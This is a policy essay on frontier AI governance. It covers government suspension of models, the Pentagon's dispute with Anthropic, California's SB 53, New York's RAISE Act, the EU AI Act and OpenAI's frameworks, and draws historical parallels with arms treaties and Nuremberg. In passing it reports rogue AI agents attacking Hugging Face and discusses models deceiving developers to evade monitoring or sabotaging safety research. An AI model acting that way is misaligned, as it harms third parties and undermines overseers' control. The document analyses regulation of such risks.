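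The case for suspending Fable 5 in particular is weaker. If other models had the same abilities, attackers could have switched to them, and the shutdown would have deprived legitimate users of a useful tool for little gain in security. The government may have known of a threat specific to Fable 5, but it did not publicly disclose one. The hours of begging suggest that officials were worried but don't show that their worry was justified.

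The Atlantic Council would keep an emergency power but limit it. Officials would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspended a model already in public use. They would have to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after thirty days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The thirty-day limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were offline for only nineteen days. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to describe the harm from Fable 5 and answer the argument that other models posed the same risk.

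### Legal authority and the courts

The order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI need separate legal analysis. The Commerce Department's order used export control powers that Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the dispute is about whether the department used them properly. The Atlantic Council argues that export controls on AI normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut off an entire service for every foreign national. The request to OpenAI was not based on any such statute, but officials may ask a company to wait and the company may agree.

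A request of this kind is hard to challenge. Judges can strike down an unlawful order, but an informal request may leave them no order to strike down. The company also has a reason not to sue officials whose goodwill it will need for its next model. Courts do sometimes treat a request as a threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with the group. But someone has to be willing to sue, and the association, unlike the insurers, had little to lose by doing so.

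Courts review even a formal export-control order less closely than most federal decisions, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond anything the 2018 act allowed, but those claims are usually harder to win than an argument that an agency ignored the evidence.

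The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review of any order restricting a model, whichever statute the government uses. This would improve a company's chance of winning but would not prevent its losses while it waits for a ruling. A court would also need to be able to suspend a doubtful order within days.

### Secrecy and favouritism

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact questions in a hacking test could train a model to pass it. But officials can publish a rule without publishing the test. De Mooy gives the example of encryption software. Export rules long stated the key lengths that made a product subject to controls, so companies could work out their obligations even though the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

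Unpredictable enforcement may also weaken verification. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers, including Anthropic. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may share less with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to a shutdown. It therefore proposes review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer, and says the Commerce Department should restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. The second proposal may partly defeat the first, because CAISI's conclusions could still be used against a developer. Mandatory access would avoid this problem but would need a statute.

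Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives early access to one political party but not the other, or approves a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while blocking a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But without published criteria or reasons, officials would struggle to refute even a false accusation of favouritism.

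Just Security also describes a risk of favouritism towards the industry's leaders. The largest developers help design the framework and choose the trusted partners, which can give them influence over who uses the newest models. A smaller company may struggle to compete if its rivals' customers receive those models months earlier. Large developers might therefore prefer private bargaining to a public law, even though bargaining occasionally delays their own releases.

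### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can also use leverage to make a company give up a safety commitment. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries and that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic.

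The Center for American Progress reports that the government acted against Anthropic the day before OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems. Every developer could see that insisting on a restriction might lead the government to act against it too, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI accepted weaker terms out of fear.

Anthropic went to court with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court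 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals ruling creates a problem for any developer that wants to enforce limits on how customers use its models. To enforce a limit, the developer must keep some influence over the model after selling access, and the government can cite that influence as a reason to exclude the developer. The military has a legitimate interest in software that a supplier cannot disable during an operation, but it could have protected that interest by buying from another supplier, without labelling Anthropic a risk.

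### How long do the commitments last?

The attorneys general obtained lasting commitments from OpenAI, mostly about who makes safety decisions and on what grounds. The commitments don't list tests that a model must pass, which is understandable because the attorneys general were reviewing a charity's restructuring, not a particular model. The attorneys general also can't demand new terms whenever the technology changes.

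OpenAI is preparing to list on the stock market, Reuters reports, which may give governments another opportunity. If the listing would weaken the nonprofit's special shares, the nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice, and the state could threaten to go to court. If OpenAI left those shares untouched, the state would need other grounds to intervene.

Federal officials can negotiate new terms for each new model, so their leverage is more flexible but less reliable as a source of rules. A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409, and a new commerce secretary could interpret "coordinate" differently. The California memorandum is harder to undo, though a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it.

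| | OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Federal control of model releases, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Charity law in California and Delaware | Export-control law for Anthropic's models; no statute for the voluntary scheme or the GPT-5.6 request |
| Publicity | Public memorandum, but an unpublished contract on the safety committee's approval right | Public executive order, but an unpublished framework and only an outline of Anthropic's conditions |
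| Precision | Clear on notice, board membership and deadlines; vague on what the mission requires | Clear on who may receive Mythos 5; other known conditions vague |
| Verification | Regular meetings, advance notice and annual public reports; no independent monitor | Classified NSA tests and government access before release; no duty to report results publicly |
| Court review | San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes | Limited for export-control orders; difficult where a company complies with a request |
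| Durability | Ends only if both parties agree in writing | Depends on the officials in office |

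## How do new statutes turn company promises into duties?

Officials who bargain with one developer at a time have to start again with the next. A legislature can impose the same duty on every developer, but a detailed safety rule may be out of date within a year or two. California and New York have tried to avoid this problem by leaving the details to the companies. A large developer must write and publish its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following it. The European Union also relies on company frameworks, but gives its regulator more power to question them.

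### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

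The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

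Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside evaluator will test the safeguards of every model above a certain capability level. If the company skipped the evaluator, it used to risk mainly embarrassment, and now it also risks a penalty. It can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently drop the promise, release a model the next day and publish the change up to four weeks later. But its report on the model would have to describe the steps it took under the framework, so hiding the change would be risky.

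### Which incidents must developers report?

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

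According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the act did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called that a mistake. Nobody died or was physically injured, so the attack did not meet the test for loss of control. A prosecutor might try to use the clause on deception, but would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that their conduct revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

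California legislators narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn officials before anyone is hurt. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the act, asked California in August to strengthen it.

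### Who would notice a breach?

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or give any official the right to inspect a developer's systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general can subpoena a company, as Bonta did with OpenAI in September 2026, but needs some reason to begin investigating.

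The whistleblower rules are therefore central to the act. They protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, and can sue over any retaliation. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

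Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. These protections are useful but don't cover everyone who might see a breach. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protections. Employees whose jobs aren't covered have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the new rules don't protect disclosures to journalists.

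Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They argue that early rules may entrench ineffective practices, but waiting for evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their safeguards and generates evidence that can inform later laws. They conclude that California still needs stronger institutions for evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that might fully automate AI research. They also identify choices officials must make early, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first.

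The Carnegie account presents government verification as half of the approach, but the act provides much more for disclosure than for verification. The report's recommendations imply as much. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the result, including one writer now at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser at OpenAI. These ties don't discredit the findings, particularly since the findings support more scrutiny of developers.

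### Is a $1 million penalty enough?

Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. The Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version allowed $10 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

With *p* as the chance of detection and *G* as the gain from a breach, as before, the deterrence condition for *n* violations at the maximum penalty is

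*p* × *n* × $1 million ≥ *G*

A failure to publish a framework is easy to detect, so *p* is close to 1. If the company would save $200,000 by not writing one, a single penalty of $1 million is ample. Skipping an expensive safeguard is different. Suppose that a company releases a model without the safeguard, publishes an incomplete report and makes a misleading statement about compliance. If a court treats these as three violations and the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is

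0.5 × 3 × $1 million = $1.5 million

A company with revenue of $120 million a day, roughly Anthropic's average in the first nine months of 2026, earns enough to cover the maximum penalty of $1 million every 12 minutes. Covering the original $10 million maximum would have taken two hours. The penalties can therefore make companies publish documents, but they are too small to make a company keep an expensive promise in one of those documents.

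A company that breaches SB 53 may face more than the act's own penalty. The attorney general could probably also cite the breach as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law and ask a court to delay a release until the company installs the promised safeguard.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter bill and moved closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, because she thought its obligations were too broad and not specific enough. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

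The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and Davis Polk notes that frontier developers will also file disclosures and report safety incidents.

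The more important difference from California is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce rules. If companies publish vague frameworks, the department may be able to require more detail without a new statute. How well this works will depend largely on whether the department hires people who understand frontier models, since most of its experience is with banks and insurers.

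### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the companies covered.

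These duties began to apply in August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet the duties, and a company that refuses to sign it must show compliance in another way. The code asks developers of the riskiest models to write a safety and security framework, define levels of risk and justify a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53, by contrast, only requires a company to describe its approach and follow it.

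Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of that size could deter a breach worth up to $600 million, 400 times as much as in the California example. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

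These powers make the EU's rules much stronger on paper. But the Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before fining it. A first fine by December 2026, four months after the power to fine began, would have been unusually quick.

### The first allegations under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this classification required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

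OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

The relevant passage is a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column explains the risks of a model with high hacking ability and mentions long-range autonomy. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", without any condition about autonomy. The plain wording therefore favours the Midas Project.

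OpenAI has a better argument in the framework's appendix, which lets it meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot carry out the dangerous tasks autonomously. But the company admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks". This description is not conclusive, because a model might write software for hours without being able to conduct a cyberattack alone.

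SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might not protect OpenAI. The state would still need to establish how widely the company used the model internally and what its tests found. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. CBS News described California's November lawsuit against OpenAI as a case about public nuisance and unfair competition.

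The Midas Project made another allegation in September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The group said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to resolve, because a court can compare the promise with what OpenAI published without having to measure a model's autonomy.

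### OpenAI's two frameworks

If a company can face penalties for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to make the framework less demanding. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework but in May 2026 published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI presents it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework before SB 53 took effect.

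| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
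| Most dangerous level of hacking ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to halt development; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Next level down | Specified security controls, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | "Appropriate" safeguards that OpenAI selects for the model |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers AI agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers some internal use, for risks of evading oversight |
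| A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards under certain conditions | No such clause |
| Revision | Review at least once a year | Assess at least once a year, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |

The legal framework covers smaller disasters and adds loss of control as a category, which gives the September allegation a clearer basis. It also omits the clause that would let OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. Under that clause, OpenAI would still have to announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor.

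The duties themselves are weaker in the newer framework. Both frameworks describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the older one requires OpenAI to halt development. The newer one permits continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which may imply that OpenAI would otherwise stop but doesn't clearly promise it. It also omits the list of safeguards at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the same dispute arose again, a critic would have to argue that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate", which is much harder to prove.

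The older framework wasn't always precise either, though the order to halt was one of its clearer rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk could describe the right standard for almost any dangerous ability.

OpenAI (2026) presents the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says the framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. There is a reasonable case for keeping such practices separate from legal duties. Researchers can then try an ambitious safeguard and revise it when it fails, without a lawyer treating each revision as a possible violation. Companies might also publish fewer goals if every one became enforceable.

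SB 53 was supposed to hold companies to the safety plans they had already announced. If a company can choose which plan is binding, it can keep its strictest promises voluntary. California might answer that both of OpenAI's documents count, because the act defines a framework broadly enough to include the older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI says that the two together describe its practices. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. OpenAI could therefore still face a penalty for secretly ignoring the Preparedness Framework while claiming to follow it, but the state would have a much weaker case if OpenAI openly abandoned the promise to halt development.

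### Federal law and the states

Congress could replace these state laws with a national standard, and President Trump has tried to move toward one without waiting for Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order objected to the possibility of fifty conflicting sets of rules. But a president cannot repeal a state statute, and the federal government can displace one only through an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Congress has been reluctant to act, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

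The FRONTIER Act would go further than state laws by adding independent verification and a power to suspend dangerous development, but its text was still not settled in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, in early June. Neither has become law, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

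OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) in the same week as the Obernolte-Trahan draft. It proposes building a national framework on the state laws and strengthening CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt rules that California, New York and Illinois had developed first.

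The effect of such a law would depend on whether Congress let states add stricter duties. If it copied SB 53 and barred stricter state rules, Illinois could lose the annual outside audits that it plans to require from 2028, and developers that already comply with California's law would take on few new duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard partly because it has no systematic verification. One national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty conflicting ones, but such conflict is mostly hypothetical for frontier developers while the main state laws are so similar.

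### Do the rules favour large companies?

Large developers already had lawyers, safety teams and published frameworks when legislators began writing these laws. SB 53's findings state that the major companies had made such frameworks an industry practice, and the act requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Companies that help form that consensus can influence what courts and regulators expect of other developers.

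Compliance also costs a smaller company more in proportion to its revenue. If writing a framework, maintaining records and preparing reports costs $4 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.8% of it on compliance, while one with $40 billion spends 0.01%. OpenAI's support for a national law based on state rules is consistent with this concern, since OpenAI could meet such rules more easily than a new competitor.

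The details of SB 53 considerably weaken the objection that it keeps competitors out. A company with revenue of $500 million or less has no duty to publish a framework, even if it trains a frontier model. Companies that must publish one can start from a free template that METR (2025) drew mainly from the EU code. SB 53 also lets a new competitor write its own framework instead of copying OpenAI's procedures. And OpenAI opposed the act before it passed, which suggests that the company did not expect it to keep competitors out.

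The objection is stronger against the EU's rules, which can apply to a start-up with little revenue if it trains a large enough model. It would also be stronger against compulsory audits or licences, which cost more and could delay a company that has only one product to sell. Yet exempting small companies reduces safety, because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer earns little. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and legislators may then need to act again. A regulator could reduce the conflict by basing the duty to test on a model's abilities and helping small developers pay for the tests.

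## How were binding rules set after wars?

A legislature that regulates AI developers can rely on courts and police that already exist. Governments that wanted to bind other states after twentieth-century wars had no such institutions above them, so they had to create both the rule and a way to enforce it. They disarmed Germany after 1919, limited the largest navies in 1922, tried Nazi leaders in 1945–46, failed to agree on controlling atomic energy in 1946 and disarmed Iraq after 1991. These attempts differed in who had authority to make the rule, how anyone checked compliance, what penalty a breach carried and how long the rule lasted.

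### The disarmament of Germany

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victorious Allies imposed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men. *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (Nuremberg Trials Project, 1919) also required Germany to abolish conscription, dissolve its General Staff and give up tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. The Allies' authority came from winning the war. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) recounts that the Allies excluded Germany from the peace conference and refused to negotiate when its delegates set conditions for accepting these terms. The clauses open by justifying Germany's disarmament as a way to let a general limitation of all nations' armaments begin, but the other nations never agreed on one.

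Inter-Allied commissions of control checked Germany's compliance. Article 205, in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, let them go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. Germany had to give them documents, supply labour to destroy weapons and pay their expenses. The US State Department's figures for the three commissions add up to about 29 million gold marks, while Tanner puts the cost above 38 million by 1924. The military commission made 33,381 inspections and paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they helped it find.

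By the spring of 1922, according to a newspaper count that Tanner cites, Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns. But the inspectors could not tell what share of Germany's weapons this was, because the German army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons without Allied supervision. The treaty did not define "war material", so officers decided case by case whether things like sporting rifles counted. Marshal Foch of France had proposed a limit on military spending, but the treaty did not include one, and Germany invested heavily in military research. The German army moved its most serious violations to the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' reach, where it arranged to build tanks at Kazan, experiment with poison gas at Saratov and train pilots at Lipetsk.

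The Allies' main sanction was to occupy territory. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, and Germany visibly sped up its disarmament. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, and the German authorities responded with passive resistance that stopped most inspections for almost two years. The threat therefore achieved more than the occupation, though the two concerned different breaches.

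When inspections resumed, the Allies made more than 2,000 visits over five months and found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases, according to Tanner. But *Germany's Rifle Stores*, a 1925 news report in Papers Past, says the commission found that nearly all the infractions of 1922 still needed correcting. Both findings may be right, because a percentage gives every term equal weight. The remaining violations included the survival of the General Staff and the training of irregular forces, which mattered more to Germany's ability to rearm than most of the terms it had met.

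The Allies knew about these violations and withdrew the commission anyway, on 31 January 1927. The Locarno Pact of 1925 had improved relations between Germany and its western neighbours, and a British member of the commission later said the withdrawal was a concession made to secure that agreement. In the last weeks before the Allies decided, the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German military was making warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union, but the Allies took no action. According to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*, a commission report describing hidden arms and training aimed at war stayed secret from 1927 until 1933, when a Belgian senator had parts of it published. By then Hitler was in power, and nobody stopped him when he openly reintroduced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936.

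Inspection also caused resentment. Time's *Momentous Transition* described some 200 Allied officers who had lived well at Germany's expense for seven years, each with a car and a German chauffeur. Tanner argues that such humiliation eventually outweighed the security gains. This is hard to establish because Germans had many other grievances and inspection did improve security for a time. Even counting its illegally trained troops, Germany in the 1920s could not have matched France's active army.

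### The Washington Naval Treaty

Nobody imposed the Washington Naval Treaty on a defeated enemy. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had all been on the winning side in the First World War, and they signed it in February 1922 to stop an expensive race to build battleships. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets ceilings on the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships other than aircraft carriers:

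| Country | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan could therefore have 60% as much tonnage as the United States in both categories. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty named the ships each country could keep and specified how to scrap the others. Countries had six months to make most of their surplus ships unfit for combat and eighteen months to finish disposing of them.

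Japan accepted the smaller share because the United States and Britain agreed in return not to add fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, the historian Roger Dingman wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010. An American fleet in Japanese waters would then have had no nearby bases to supply it, so 60% of the tonnage gave Japan more security than the ratio suggests.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. When a country replaced a ship, it had to give the others the new ship's main dimensions and its keel-laying and completion dates. This was reasonable for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. The signatories also set no penalty. If one gave two years' notice, the treaty would end for all, though not before the end of 1936. The deterrent to leaving was that the others could start building again, and the United States could outbuild anyone.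 This is close to the rule in the repeated game described earlier, in which each company keeps its promise until the other breaks it. Because of the notice period, a country that left openly could also gain little from surprise.

The treaty worked well for about five years, according to Dingman. Countries scrapped ships as it required and cut their naval budgets. But it limited only the size and guns of cruisers, not their number, so countries began to compete in cruisers instead. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser limits in 1927, and another in London succeeded in 1930 after a fierce dispute inside the Japanese government. An assassin shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi a few weeks after he won approval for the London agreement, and opponents of the treaties gradually took over the Japanese navy.

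Japan gave notice in December 1934 and walked out of the last negotiations in January 1936. The treaty expired at the end of that year, after a little over thirteen years in force. Japan's finance minister, Takahashi, kept opposing a naval build-up until rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht uses the treaty to argue that countries limit a race only when their political incentives change. In his account, Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. Dingman partly supports this by stressing domestic politics and the economy. Leaders in the 1920s thought that cutting military spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they thought the opposite. But incentives alone did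 not produce an agreement. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference with a list of specific ships to scrap, and his government was ready to build more if the others refused.

### Nuremberg and retroactive law

The governments that tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg had to judge conduct for which no agreed criminal code existed. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union wrote one in London in August 1945, after the war in Europe had ended. Under the *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945), the tribunal could punish three kinds of crime:

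- crimes against peace, such as planning or waging a war of aggression
- war crimes, such as murdering prisoners or plundering property
- crimes against humanity, such as exterminating or enslaving civilians, even where national law allowed it

Each of the four governments appointed one judge, and the defendants could not challenge the appointments. At least three judges had to agree to convict, and nobody could appeal. A defendant's official position was no defence, and following orders could at most reduce the sentence. Defendants could have lawyers, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The tribunal tried 22 men, one in his absence. It acquitted three and sentenced twelve to death.

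#### The objection and the tribunal's answer

The defence relied on the maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, or "no crime without a law". It argued that aggressive war might have been wrong in 1939, but no statute had made it a crime, set a punishment for it or created a court to try it. People can't obey a law that does not exist yet, and a government that can write one afterwards can punish anyone it likes.

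The International Military Tribunal (1946) first said that the Charter bound it. The Allies could legislate for Germany because Germany had surrendered to them unconditionally, so the judges did not strictly need to decide whether aggression had been a crime before the Charter. This explains why the tribunal had power over the defendants, but not why using it was fair.

The judges then argued that the maxim was "in general a principle of justice" and did not limit what a sovereign could do. The maxim is meant to protect people who could not have known they were doing wrong. The defendants had attacked neighbouring states in defiance of treaties that at least some of them must have known about, so the judges thought it would be more unjust to let them go than to punish them.

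To support this, they cited the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and many other countries renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The defence replied that the pact did not call war a crime or provide for any court. The judges pointed out that the Hague Convention of 1907, which forbids poisoned weapons and other methods of war, did not call breaches crimes or provide for a court either, yet military courts had for years punished individuals for breaking its rules. They also rejected the argument that only states could break international law, since crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

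The comparison with the Hague Convention is weaker than the tribunal suggested. Soldiers in 1939 could know that courts had punished the mistreatment of prisoners, but no court had punished a leader for starting a war. A treaty can make an act unlawful for a state without making it a crime for the person who ordered it, just as a company can breach a contract without its chief executive committing a crime. Steiner and Alston's *Comment on the Nuremberg Trials* fairly distinguishes the law that had deep roots from the law that was a significant development. The war crimes charges belong largely in the older group and the charge of aggression in the newer one. The sentences partly reflect this. Rudolf Hess, convicted only of crimes against peace and the related conspiracy, received life imprisonment rather than death.

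A later American tribunal at Nuremberg defended the approach more broadly, in a judgment that the Mazal Library reproduces. It argued that international law grows through decisions on particular events, so a strict ban on retroactive judgments would have strangled it "at birth". The argument holds for courts that develop law gradually from earlier cases, but it is less convincing as a defence of a charter that four governments wrote for one group of defendants.

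#### Judge Pal's dissent

The Allies held a similar trial of Japanese leaders in Tokyo, under a charter issued by the American commander, Douglas MacArthur. Most of the eleven judges adopted the Nuremberg tribunal's reasoning, but Radhabinod Pal of India would have acquitted all 25 defendants on every count.

Pal argued that military victory gave the Allies the right to hold trials under existing law, but not to invent crimes. He also thought the Kellogg–Briand Pact had not made war illegal, let alone criminal. Its signatories had kept the right to defend themselves, and each judged for itself whether its war was defensive, so in his view the pact placed no real legal limit on them. He also objected that only the defeated faced trial, and he thought the American decision to use atomic bombs was the closest parallel in the Pacific war to the orders of Nazi leaders.

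Pal did not deny that Japanese forces had committed atrocities, but he did not think the prosecution had proved that the defendants were responsible for them. His argument about the pact is strong, and it applies beyond war. A safety framework has the same weakness if the developer alone decides whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold. His conclusion is harder to accept in full, because some claims of self-defence are so implausible that a court can easily reject them.

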